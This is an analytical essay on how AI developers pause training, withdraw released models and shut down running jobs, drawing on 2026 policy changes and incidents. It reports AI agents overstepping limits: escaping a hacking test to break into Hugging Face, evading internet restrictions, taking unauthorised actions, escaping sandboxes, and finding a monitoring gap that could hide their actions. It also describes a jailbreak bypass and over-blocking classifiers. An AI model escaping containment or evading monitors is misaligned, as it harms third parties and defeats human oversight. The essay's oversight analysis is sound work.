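Exemptions for safety work are harder to police. Anthropic's wait covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, and there are good reasons to let a new model help with security or look for faults in itself. But the same project can improve both safety and capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. Faster code for running safety tests may also speed up training. Researchers who want to use the new model have an incentive to describe such projects as safety work.

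A stricter rule would treat any project with a substantial capability benefit as capability research and require staff to record its purpose before they start. Some useful safety work would then have to wait. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it gave priority to safety and alignment research while moving work to more secure environments after the Hugging Face attack. Misclassifying a project there would have affected only which project moved first, but under a waiting period it could let a new model start work on its successor before the period ends.

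Delay also holds back research. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. Some of the lost work might have made models safer, and a company that waits alone may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic gives a similar reason for refusing to follow its own industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

At today's pace, this is a weak objection to a 14-day wait, since Anthropic can keep using its previous model. It is a stronger objection to a wait of 60 or 90 days, particularly if rivals don't wait. But if new generations arrived every few weeks, staff would have less time to examine each one, and the longer wait would justify delaying much more research.

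## Withdrawing a released model or stopping a running one

A developer may learn only after release that a model is more dangerous than expected, and may then have to restrict the model or take it down.

### How a released model comes to be over a threshold

Testers may have missed part of what the model can do. In a 2024 review of the first year under its policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or taking the best of several attempts. An attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a correct answer gets much more from the model than a tester who allows it only one attempt. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

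New tools can also push a model over a capability threshold. A model that only writes text can explain how to attack a computer network, and the same model may be able to carry out the attack once it can run code and reach the internet. Developers often add such tools after release, and customers build their own, which the developer may never see.

Safeguards can fail even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic might release a model with dangerous knowledge because filters block the dangerous answers. If someone then finds a reliable way around those filters, the reason for allowing the release no longer holds.

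The company may also rewrite the threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which now depends on whether a model can substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists. In July it changed its threshold for automated AI research so that a model doesn't cross it if AI tools are greatly speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing. Both changes seem to make it easier to keep released models below the thresholds. A stricter definition could immediately put a model that millions of people already use over the threshold.

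Some findings are uncertain from the start. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it wanted. As an extra precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Later evidence could overturn a finding like this even if nobody made a mistake.

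A developer that discovers any of these problems can switch on stronger safeguards instead of withdrawing the model. Withdrawal is for cases where those safeguards aren't ready or don't work.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer could first approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as the full standard but were quicker or simpler to set up. For example, Anthropic might make its automated monitoring more sensitive to guard against misuse, or move the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network to guard against theft. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed least for customers. The two officers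 had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

If interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one. It could bring the original model back once that model met the standard. If the problem was security, Anthropic would delete the weights.

Deletion makes sense here because thieves can steal a model even if no customer is using it. But it would destroy a model the company had spent heavily to train, and Anthropic had the resources to build an isolated network instead in nearly every case. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the stronger restrictions. The clause promised prompt action but set no deadline. Anthropic's own leaders decided whether an interim measure was good enough, and the company would lose money if they decided it wasn't.

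xAI approached the problem from the other end in its August 2025 framework. If it judged that letting a system keep running would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, it would shut the system down completely for a time, until it had worked out a more targeted response. This order suits an emergency in which nobody yet understands the cause. But xAI wrote the provision for an imminent threat, so a bad test result on a model that was causing no visible trouble might not trigger it.

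Anthropic has since dropped its clause, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains no promise to take down or replace a released model, or to delete weights. The company says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. It also promises to delay deployment in certain situations that depend on what its competitors are doing. It must weigh the benefits of released models against the risks in its Risk Reports, but the policy doesn't specify what happens to a model if the risks are greater. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer would decide.

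Anthropic says it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. That is a good reason not to specify now what kind of filter a model will need in 2028, but a weaker reason to drop a withdrawal clause, since taking a model down will involve much the same steps then as now.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no procedure for withdrawing a released model. Meta's instructions for its two thresholds cover only unreleased models. A company can withdraw a model without a written procedure, but with one, customers know what to expect and staff have something to point to when a withdrawal would be expensive.

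### A range of responses

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer could do after a bad release, from restricting individual users to removing the model from the market. It draws on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. The table lists responses of this kind and the preparation each would need.

| Response | When it fits | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
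| Block or restrict particular users | A few accounts are causing the danger | Identity checks that stop banned users from opening new accounts |
| Limit how often people can use the model | Misuse takes many attempts or a lot of computing | Limits that the developer can change quickly, with exceptions for essential services |
| Switch off a tool or a subject | The danger comes from one function, such as running code | Separate controls for each function, and an older model to take over the blocked requests |
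| Forbid certain uses | The model is unsafe in one setting but acceptable elsewhere | Contract terms, and a way to detect the forbidden use |
| Remove the model for everyone | Narrower responses fail, or nobody yet knows how far the danger extends | A fallback model, notice to customers, and a rehearsed shutdown |

A narrower response disrupts fewer people, so a developer can justify it on weaker evidence. But the developer has to know what is causing the danger. Banning five accounts doesn't help if the method their users relied on is already on a public forum, where others can find it.

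O'Brien and his co-authors recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, set up dedicated teams with incident plans, and agree with customers in advance that the developer may make these corrections. Their recommendations don't cover models with published weights.

A fallback model has to be able to do the customers' work, and the developer needs enough computing capacity to run it for everyone at short notice. The model also has to be safe, and when a developer's models are improving quickly, the previous one may be close to the same threshold. The developer may then have to go back two generations to find a model that is clearly below it.

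Warning customers a week before a shutdown would also give attackers a week to use the model. The UK government's advice is to tell customers beforehand that a withdrawal could happen. This avoids the problem because customers know to keep a second model ready without being told the date.

Rehearsals show whether the plan works. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to write procedures for pausing training when a model reaches a threshold, for handling a security incident involving the weights, and for responding to a severe jailbreak or other weakness in a released model, which could include restricting access in an emergency. The company also promised to run exercises. These might reveal that the only person who can authorise a shutdown is on a flight, or that a cloud partner would keep serving the model after Anthropic had stopped. Version 3.4 no longer requires these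 procedures or exercises.

In October 2024, Anthropic had described a more detailed plan for jailbreaks. Staff would patch the weakness or, if a patch was not ready, change the model's standing instructions to reinforce its limits. Cases that needed judgement would go to human reviewers. The ASL-3 standard also required Anthropic to state in advance what evidence would show that a released system was operating within the accepted range of risk. This helps with withdrawal decisions because a company that has written down these criteria will find it harder to explain away signs that its safeguards have stopped working.

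### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw its most capable public model from all users three days after its release. None of the company's own capability thresholds required the withdrawal.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government placed both under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners.

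Steptoe, a law firm, explained that giving a foreign national abroad access to a controlled product is an export and needs a licence. Giving a foreign national access inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country and also needs a licence. The order therefore applied according to users' nationality, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company suspended both models for all users because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality as people logged in.

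The government cited national security. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Steptoe, citing Axios, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and gave nobody a new ability. It tested other models on the same software flaws and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. While Fable 5 was still offline, the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

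Part of the dispute is over what counts as a failed safeguard. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor bypass unlocks only these requests, a more serious one unlocks a single harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic put Amazon's discovery in the mildest group and said that nobody had yet found a universal bypass.

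Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, it said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible. It warned that companies might be unable to release any new model if one narrow bypass were enough to take a model offline. But it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

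Anthropic's tests of other models are a strong argument against withdrawing Fable 5, because removing it barely inconveniences an attacker who can get the same help from a small model already on sale. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. On 12 June the government could not have known whether the same method would work on something worse. A short suspension while experts checked would have been easier to defend than the deemed-export controls, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called "just absurd". Those controls were based on nationality, but an American citizen could misuse the model as easily as a foreigner.

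The withdrawal also harmed security, because the partners using Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software lost access at the same time as everyone else. A group of security leaders led by Alex Stamos complained in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown.

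On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

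The measure that brought the model back was mild by the standards of version 2.2 of the policy, which had listed using a less capable model for dangerous subjects among its interim measures. If Anthropic had received the report privately and been given two weeks, it could probably have fixed the problem while nearly all of its users kept access to the model. The episode therefore supports fast, narrow corrections more than full withdrawal.

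Anthropic warned that the stronger classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article whose publisher disclosed a connection to Amazon's board, some users complained within days that the model refused basic questions about biology and was more restricted in coding. The article describes the case as the first in which government intervention led to general access to a model being suspended.

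Anthropic's policy could not have settled the matter either way, because none of its thresholds covered people using a model to break into computers. That gap also existed when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic revised the policy on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 came back, but none of the five changes it listed dealt with cyber misuse or withdrawing a model.

It did propose a way to judge future bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each one on four questions:

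- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that already exist?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find out about it?

Amazon's discovery would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale like this would help companies and officials argue about the same thing, and the first question focuses on the harm a withdrawal would prevent. But the proposal doesn't yet link any score to taking a model down. Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms that a case is among the most severe, such as a bypass that attackers are using against power grids or banks. A firmer rule would restrict access while staff were still confirming the severity.

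### Stopping a model that is running

A company that decides to stop a model must also be able to do it quickly. NDTV reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours after an alert to stop a training run by hand, and that the company later claimed a new system, Control Room, can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction.

The new system works from outside the job. Before a model produces any output, the software running it must check with Control Room that the job still has permission. A stopped job gets no further output, even if it doesn't act on the instruction to stop. This matters for a model that might resist or work around a shutdown.

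The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the instruction, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. If a company needs an hour to notice a problem and another hour to decide, cutting the shutdown from ten minutes to 35 seconds reduces the total by about 7%. To save more time, the company has to decide in advance which alerts stop a job automatically, and let people restart the job if the alarm was false.

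Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, but a released model is harder to stop cleanly. Customers may be using it for long tasks, such as moving records from one database to another, and a sudden stop could leave them half done. Some customers also reach the model through another company's cloud service. When Fable 5 returned, access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft resumed later than through Anthropic's own services. A developer needs to know before an emergency that its partners can switch a model off as quickly as the developer can.

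The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. This requirement would leave open when a company has to use that ability.

### How far to rely on withdrawal

The best argument for withdrawal is that tests before release are imperfect. When OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in internal use, the company could withdraw it, add monitoring that follows its actions over a whole task, and still get some use out of it afterwards. A company that could never reverse a release would need much stronger evidence before each one, and would probably hold back many harmless models.

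But withdrawal prevents harm only if the developer notices the problem and acts in time. If, to use invented figures, a developer noticed half of all serious misuse before the damage was done, and withdrew the model quickly enough in half of those cases, withdrawal would prevent a quarter of the harm. A developer that relaxed its release standards because it could withdraw the model later would be relying on the other three quarters of the harm not happening.

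How much withdrawal helps also depends on the danger. An attacker using a model to move through a company's network needs it at every step, so a shutdown could end the attack. A shutdown could also stop a model that is acting on its own against its developer's wishes. But someone who has asked a model for help making a pathogen can save the answers and carry on without it. For biological risks, a developer should therefore have safeguards that would be strong enough even if it never withdrew the model.

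If other people already have copies of the weights, a developer that shuts down its own service may cut off only its honest customers.

Withdrawing a model becomes harder the longer customers have depended on it. While Fable 5 was offline, Steptoe warned that a team that had standardised on one model could lose it without notice for an indefinite period, and advised firms not to let critical work depend on one tool. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers can have rebuilt their systems around it. If a hospital or bank had used a model for a year, a 19-day outage could do real damage, and the developer's managers would face intense pressure to keep the model running.

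Pressure to keep a model in service would be greatest for the model with the most users, whose misuse could also be the most widespread. Developers can reduce this pressure by keeping an older model available as a fallback and occasionally moving a small share of ordinary traffic to it. Customers would then learn which of their tasks fail on the older model before they have to rely on it, and the company would have one less reason to delay a withdrawal.

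## Pausing development and deciding when to resume

A developer that stops work on an unreleased model loses time and perhaps its place among competitors, but it has no customers to warn or move to a fallback. Companies have had pause clauses in their policies since 2023. The first public tests of these clauses came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed training six times between July and November.

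### What the clauses require

OpenAI's clause is the shortest. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that such a model needs. According to Fortune (2026), the halt would give OpenAI time to work out further protections.

Up to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. Under version 2.2, if a model needed the ASL-3 security standard before the standard was ready, Anthropic would not train any model that was equally or more capable. Staff would compare each new model with the existing one during pretraining. If the new model became as capable, they would stop the run until Anthropic had put the standard in place and established that it was sufficient.

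Meta's instruction to "stop development" applies to a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and whose risk Meta can't mitigate. A small number of experts would keep access, and Meta would protect the model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Because the threshold applies only if Meta can't mitigate the risk, Meta could keep developing a dangerous model for as long as it believed it would find a mitigation.

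Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. It could therefore choose the other steps and keep training. Its later framework is vaguer still and describes only when a risk counts as acceptable.

The clauses also differ in what would end a pause. OpenAI has to specify safeguards, which it could do by publishing a document. Anthropic had to build them and show that they were good enough, which is much harder to do quickly.

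### Why a developer would stop

A pause gives staff time to build safeguards for a model that has stopped changing. Suppose a team needs three months to protect the current model from criminal groups. If training continues, the model may by then attract a foreign intelligence service, and the team would have to start building stronger safeguards.

A pause can also keep dangerous weights from being created, which is the surest protection against theft. But the developer has to stop training before the model acquires a dangerous capability. Otherwise, a checkpoint with that capability will already be on its servers, where it could be stolen. Anthropic's old policy therefore provided for deleting weights that the company couldn't secure.

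In 2023, Anthropic gave another reason to make scaling depend on safeguards. If the company can't train its next model until the safeguards are ready, everyone who wants that model has a reason to care about them well in advance.

The incentive works only if staff expect the company to keep its word. It can also give a research team a reason to test less thoroughly, or to interpret an unclear result favorably, if finding a dangerous ability would mean losing months of work. The people who run the tests should therefore have no stake in the training schedule.

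### What stops and what continues

Which part of development to pause depends on the danger. A developer worried about theft should hold back pretraining, because it produces weights that someone could steal. If the worry is that a model will break out of its sandbox, the developer should stop RL, tests and internal use that involve tools. Models in RL often have tools, and they are rewarded for getting things done. Pretraining can continue in this case, because a model in pretraining has no tools to act with.

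A developer also has to decide how many models a pause should cover. If one model has learned to deceive its users, stopping that model may be enough. If the sandbox has a security flaw, any sufficiently capable model could exploit it, and the developer should stop them all until staff have fixed it.

Some work has to continue during a pause, because a company that stopped everything couldn't find out whether it was safe to resume. Staff need to run models to test fixes, train monitors and study what went wrong. During its August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and Fortune reported that other research and work on customer products also continued. This is reasonable if the remaining work doesn't pose the danger that prompted the pause, but even a small run can be dangerous if it gives a strong model tools.

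A developer can set the length of a pause by date or by condition. A pause with a set end date is easy to plan around, but it ends on that date even if nobody has fixed the problem. A pause that lasts until the model is "safe enough" could go on indefinitely, or end as soon as managers get impatient. A developer can combine the two by setting a minimum length and a condition that must be met before development resumes.

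### OpenAI's summer pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and that OpenAI called the result "an unprecedented cyber incident".

OpenAI restricted research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of the training for Astra, and used that time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring.

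A gap in monitoring helps explain why a pause was necessary. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its frontier models and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every job in which a model used tools. The attack began in a test, and OpenAI afterwards extended monitoring to tests in which its stronger models use tools.

On 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, it stopped any work on the model that did not meet its new security rules. Work that met the rules could continue, so the pause had no single end date. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold until OpenAI moved them into more secure environments, and Axios reported that other cyber-related research was on hold too.

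OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. In the meantime, it trained and tested on a smaller scale to see how the models behaved, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI's explanations for these pauses don't quite match. It told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its training infrastructure. Both can be true if OpenAI had already planned some of the safeguards and the attack made them urgent. But the difference matters for predicting the next pause, because if the attack was the cause,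 a similar model that caused no incident might not lead to one.

OpenAI also created a rule for much shorter pauses. Its monitoring system sends a highest-priority alert if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule rightly requires staff to rule out a problem before continuing, rather than confirm one before pausing. But it only works if staff follow it, and in September they took far longer than 30 minutes.

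### Did OpenAI halt development at Critical?

OpenAI acted earlier than its framework required. The clause applies once a model reaches Critical, and the company started pausing work on Astra 25 days before it gave the model that rating. Fortune wrote that OpenAI had determined by 18 August that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI's statement that day said only that Astra might present one.

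The pause was also narrower than the one described in the clause. Halting "further development" of a model would ordinarily mean stopping all training that makes it more capable. OpenAI let Astra training continue if the training met the new rules. When the company confirmed the rating on 1 September, it had already restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, and no general halt followed.

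OpenAI went further than the framework in one respect. It let each job resume only under the stricter controls, while the framework requires the company only to specify what safeguards would be sufficient. A job-by-job rule would probably be better than OpenAI's current clause, because staff can check whether a particular environment has the required controls. But the rule would need an outer limit, because if a company can always move work into a compliant environment, a model can keep getting more capable without anyone deciding that it should.

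The Stack, a technology publication, pointed out that stronger safeguards in monitoring, alignment or security might have prevented the July incident. On this view the pause came too late, because OpenAI used it to build protections that would have done more good before the test. OpenAI could reply that it only learned which protections it lacked from the attack. This is partly true, since nobody can foresee every way out of a sandbox. But OpenAI already knew that Sol was at its High level for cyber, and had chosen not to monitor all of Sol's work with tools.

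The pause was also too limited to slow OpenAI's research as a whole. It stopped one type of training for two weeks, while smaller runs and other research continued. That limited scope is not a fault if the aim was to repair particular environments, but OpenAI described the episode more ambitiously, as "pacing model development" and as temporarily slowing the pace of scaling. The pause is modest evidence for that description.

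### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not resume training the model involved.

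This was the broadest of the year's pauses, though its exact scope is unclear. "With tool-use" could describe all three activities or only the last. If it describes all three, OpenAI could have continued pretraining, in which models don't use tools. The restart notice supports this reading, because it mentions only RL and internal use of the models.

The incident shows that the evidence OpenAI accepted for resuming in August did not establish that its training environments were closed. OpenAI had designed its new network controls so that compromising one job or one supporting service would not be enough to give a model access to the internet. Twenty-three days after the company restarted its largest run, a single configuration error gave an agent limited access. OpenAI had said in August that it had only started to implement the new requirements, so the design may have been sound but not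 yet fully implemented.

Staff were also slow to respond, taking two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alert was highest-priority, that was five times as long as the August rule allowed.

OpenAI spent the next 11 days looking for other ways out of its research environments. Teams of its own AI agents attacked the environments and found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, along with mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. Agents used these to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used in web software. Brotli's developers had fixed the fault in the source code in February, before anyone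 knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

OpenAI resumed RL and internal use on 1 October, after making repairs and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the new approach to containment is built around offline environments. This is a sounder basis for a restart than adding another filter to a live connection, because fewer connections leave fewer places where a configuration error could matter.

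### Anthropic's two pauses

Anthropic also paused some training over the summer. In late July it reported two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The company then paused its higher-risk RL environments (the sets of tasks and tools that a model practises with) for several weeks. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause. It did so at the end of August, about two weeks after OpenAI.

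On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's other pause, a delay of its next pretraining run until January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted him as saying that the time was mainly for improving the security of the model's weights and its alignment. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

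Postponing pretraining protects against theft better than interrupting a run, because the more capable weights don't yet exist. It also gives the security team a fixed target. Amodei set a minimum of six weeks and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Combining a minimum length with a condition is a good design, but Anthropic decides whether the condition is met. If it had published the security standard it was aiming for, others could judge in January whether it had met it.

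### What triggered each pause

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Incident at Hugging Face, with early evidence about Astra | RL on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Capability: Critical could not be ruled out | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Varied by job | Each job meets the rules |
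| OpenAI, until 28 August | Incident and early evidence about Astra; more evidence of alignment needed | Largest planned RL run | Longer than two weeks | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Incident in a training run | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | Attacks on the environments, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown |
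| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | – |
| Anthropic, from November | Unmet safety goal | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on weight security and alignment |

Only the pause of 7 August followed directly from a capability level. Incidents caused or contributed to four of the other pauses. This counts against the idea that a developer will see a dangerous ability coming and stop in time. OpenAI's framework reserved a halt for models rated Critical, but the models that attacked Hugging Face did serious harm without being rated Critical.

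A company that waits for an incident before acting avoids arguments about what a test score means, because the failure has already happened. But someone has to be harmed first, and the first incident may be small or catastrophic. A capability trigger can prompt action before an incident. In August, one led OpenAI to restrict Astra, which had not been involved in the attack and had not misbehaved.

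An unmet safety goal is the earliest trigger for a pause, and the easiest for a company to use or ignore as it likes. Outsiders can't see the goal, so they don't know when a company has missed one and trained anyway. They also couldn't easily tell if a company postponed a run because its chips were late but said it was being cautious. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this. Publishing the goal would remove these doubts and make it harder for a company to quietly lower the standard when January comes.

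### Evidence for starting again

To end a pause, a developer should at least be able to show that it has fixed the cause, which takes more than closing the route a model used last time. OpenAI's September exercise was useful because the agents looked for any way out and found several unrelated to the original configuration error. The next step is to attack the repaired environment again, since a repair can fail or create a new vulnerability.

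The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted the company's summary of the results, which said OpenAI had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. That finding does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. A detectable route is tolerable only if somebody stops the model in time, so the restart depended heavily on the faster shutdown system.

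Evidence about containment also goes out of date. The agents that attacked the environment were as capable as the models OpenAI had in September, and a model that finishes training more capable than those agents may find a weakness they missed. A developer should therefore repeat the attacks at set points during the run and stop again if the model in training has become more capable than its attackers.

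Evidence about the model itself is harder to get. Before restarting its largest RL run, OpenAI used smaller runs to look for signs of misaligned behaviour. If a model learns to cheat in a small run, a larger run with the same tasks and rewards may well produce cheating too, which is a good reason to wait. Small runs can also help staff choose safer training tasks. But even if they reveal no problems, the large run could still go badly, because some behaviour may appear only with more training or greater ability.

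A developer can limit the harm from misjudging the evidence by resuming in steps. OpenAI did this earlier in the year with its long-running model, after suspending internal use because the model misbehaved. It reopened limited access under deliberately overcautious controls, then adjusted them to interrupt legitimate work less often. IT Brief New Zealand reported that, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards. Restarting a training run in steps is harder than restarting internal use because training keeps changing the model. A developer could begin with training tasks that need no tools and add riskier ones after each review that finds no problems.

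Someone other than the team that wants to resume should check all this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and the research group Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks earlier. The review was separate from the September pause, but a hidden gap in monitoring is directly relevant to whether it was safe to resume.

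OpenAI also told outsiders about the restarts late, reporting the 28 August restart four days afterwards and the 1 October restart 22 days afterwards. It had good reason not to publish details of flaws that others had yet to patch, but it could still have announced the date, the conditions it had set and who had approved the decision. If a company publishes its evidence only after resuming, outsiders cannot object in time to affect the decision to resume.

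### Rivals and lost time

The usual objection to pausing is that competitors won't pause. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between 12% and 23% of the lead over China.

Pauses may also be setting developers back further than they used to. METR found that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had about doubled in a year. At that pace, the company loses about as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in a twelve-week delay a year earlier.

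On these figures, a six-week pause is a large but manageable setback. The 11-day pause in September set OpenAI back much less, and a company could make several pauses of that length in a year without losing a lead of several months. The summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic also probably overlapped, so neither company can have gained as much on the other as it would have if only the other had paused. OpenAI could not have counted on this, since Anthropic did not disclose its pause until the end of August. A formal agreement to pause together would address the objection more directly.

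Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's delay. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially as Amodei's essay covered much more than the delay. But it counts against the assumption that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down.

Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. These reasons apply to an open-ended stop, especially by one company or country. They don't rule out a short pause with a definite purpose, and he announced one in the same essay.

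thezvi thought the argument about China weaker than Amodei made it. In his view the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and the United States has ways of managing the risk if it slows down. Amodei also has a strategic reason to stay in front. Amodei argues that a company with good safety practices puts more pressure on others to copy them if it is the leader, though he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi replied that a company can still set an example from second place, or from a tie for first. If so, a cautious company that pauses for six weeks and slips behind a rival loses some influence, but far from all of it.

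Another objection is that a pause delays progress by less than its length. While the large run waits, researchers can use the idle computing power for smaller experiments and find ways to train more efficiently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company delays a 90-day run by 42 days. If the experiments reduce the computing needed by 20%, the run will take 72 days and finish on day 114, only 24 days late. Researchers would have found some of these improvements anyway and used them in a later run, so the calculation overstates how much of the delay the experiments recover. Even so, halting one large run is a weak way to slow progress.

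This objection matters only if the aim is to slow progress. Anthropic wanted time to secure its weights before its next model existed, and it gets the full six weeks even if the later run goes faster. A company that can recover part of the lost time also loses less ground to its rivals. Someone who opposes pauses can't argue both that pauses make a company lose its lead and that smaller experiments make up for nearly all of the delay.

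A developer that wants to slow down has to limit the smaller experiments too, or give its researchers other work. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argued that Anthropic was doing more than delaying, because it was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. If those researchers stay in their new jobs after January, the move could slow Anthropic more than the delay itself. The move also puts more people on the problems that the company paused to solve.

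Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi saw no explanation of why Amodei thought he would notice this in time. Most of the pauses of 2026 began after a model had done something its developer believed it had prevented, which gives some reason to share the doubt. Amodei could make the promise more credible by naming the test results or incidents that would convince him to stop.

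## Choosing between a binding promise to pause and case-by-case judgement

In November 2026, Anthropic chose to postpone its next pretraining run. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, had dropped a written promise to pause whenever the company's safeguards fell behind its models, and left most such decisions to the company's leaders.

A company that makes a binding promise decides what it will do before much money is at stake. If it decides case by case, it can consider facts nobody foresaw, but it makes each decision when stopping is most expensive.

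### What version 3.0 replaced

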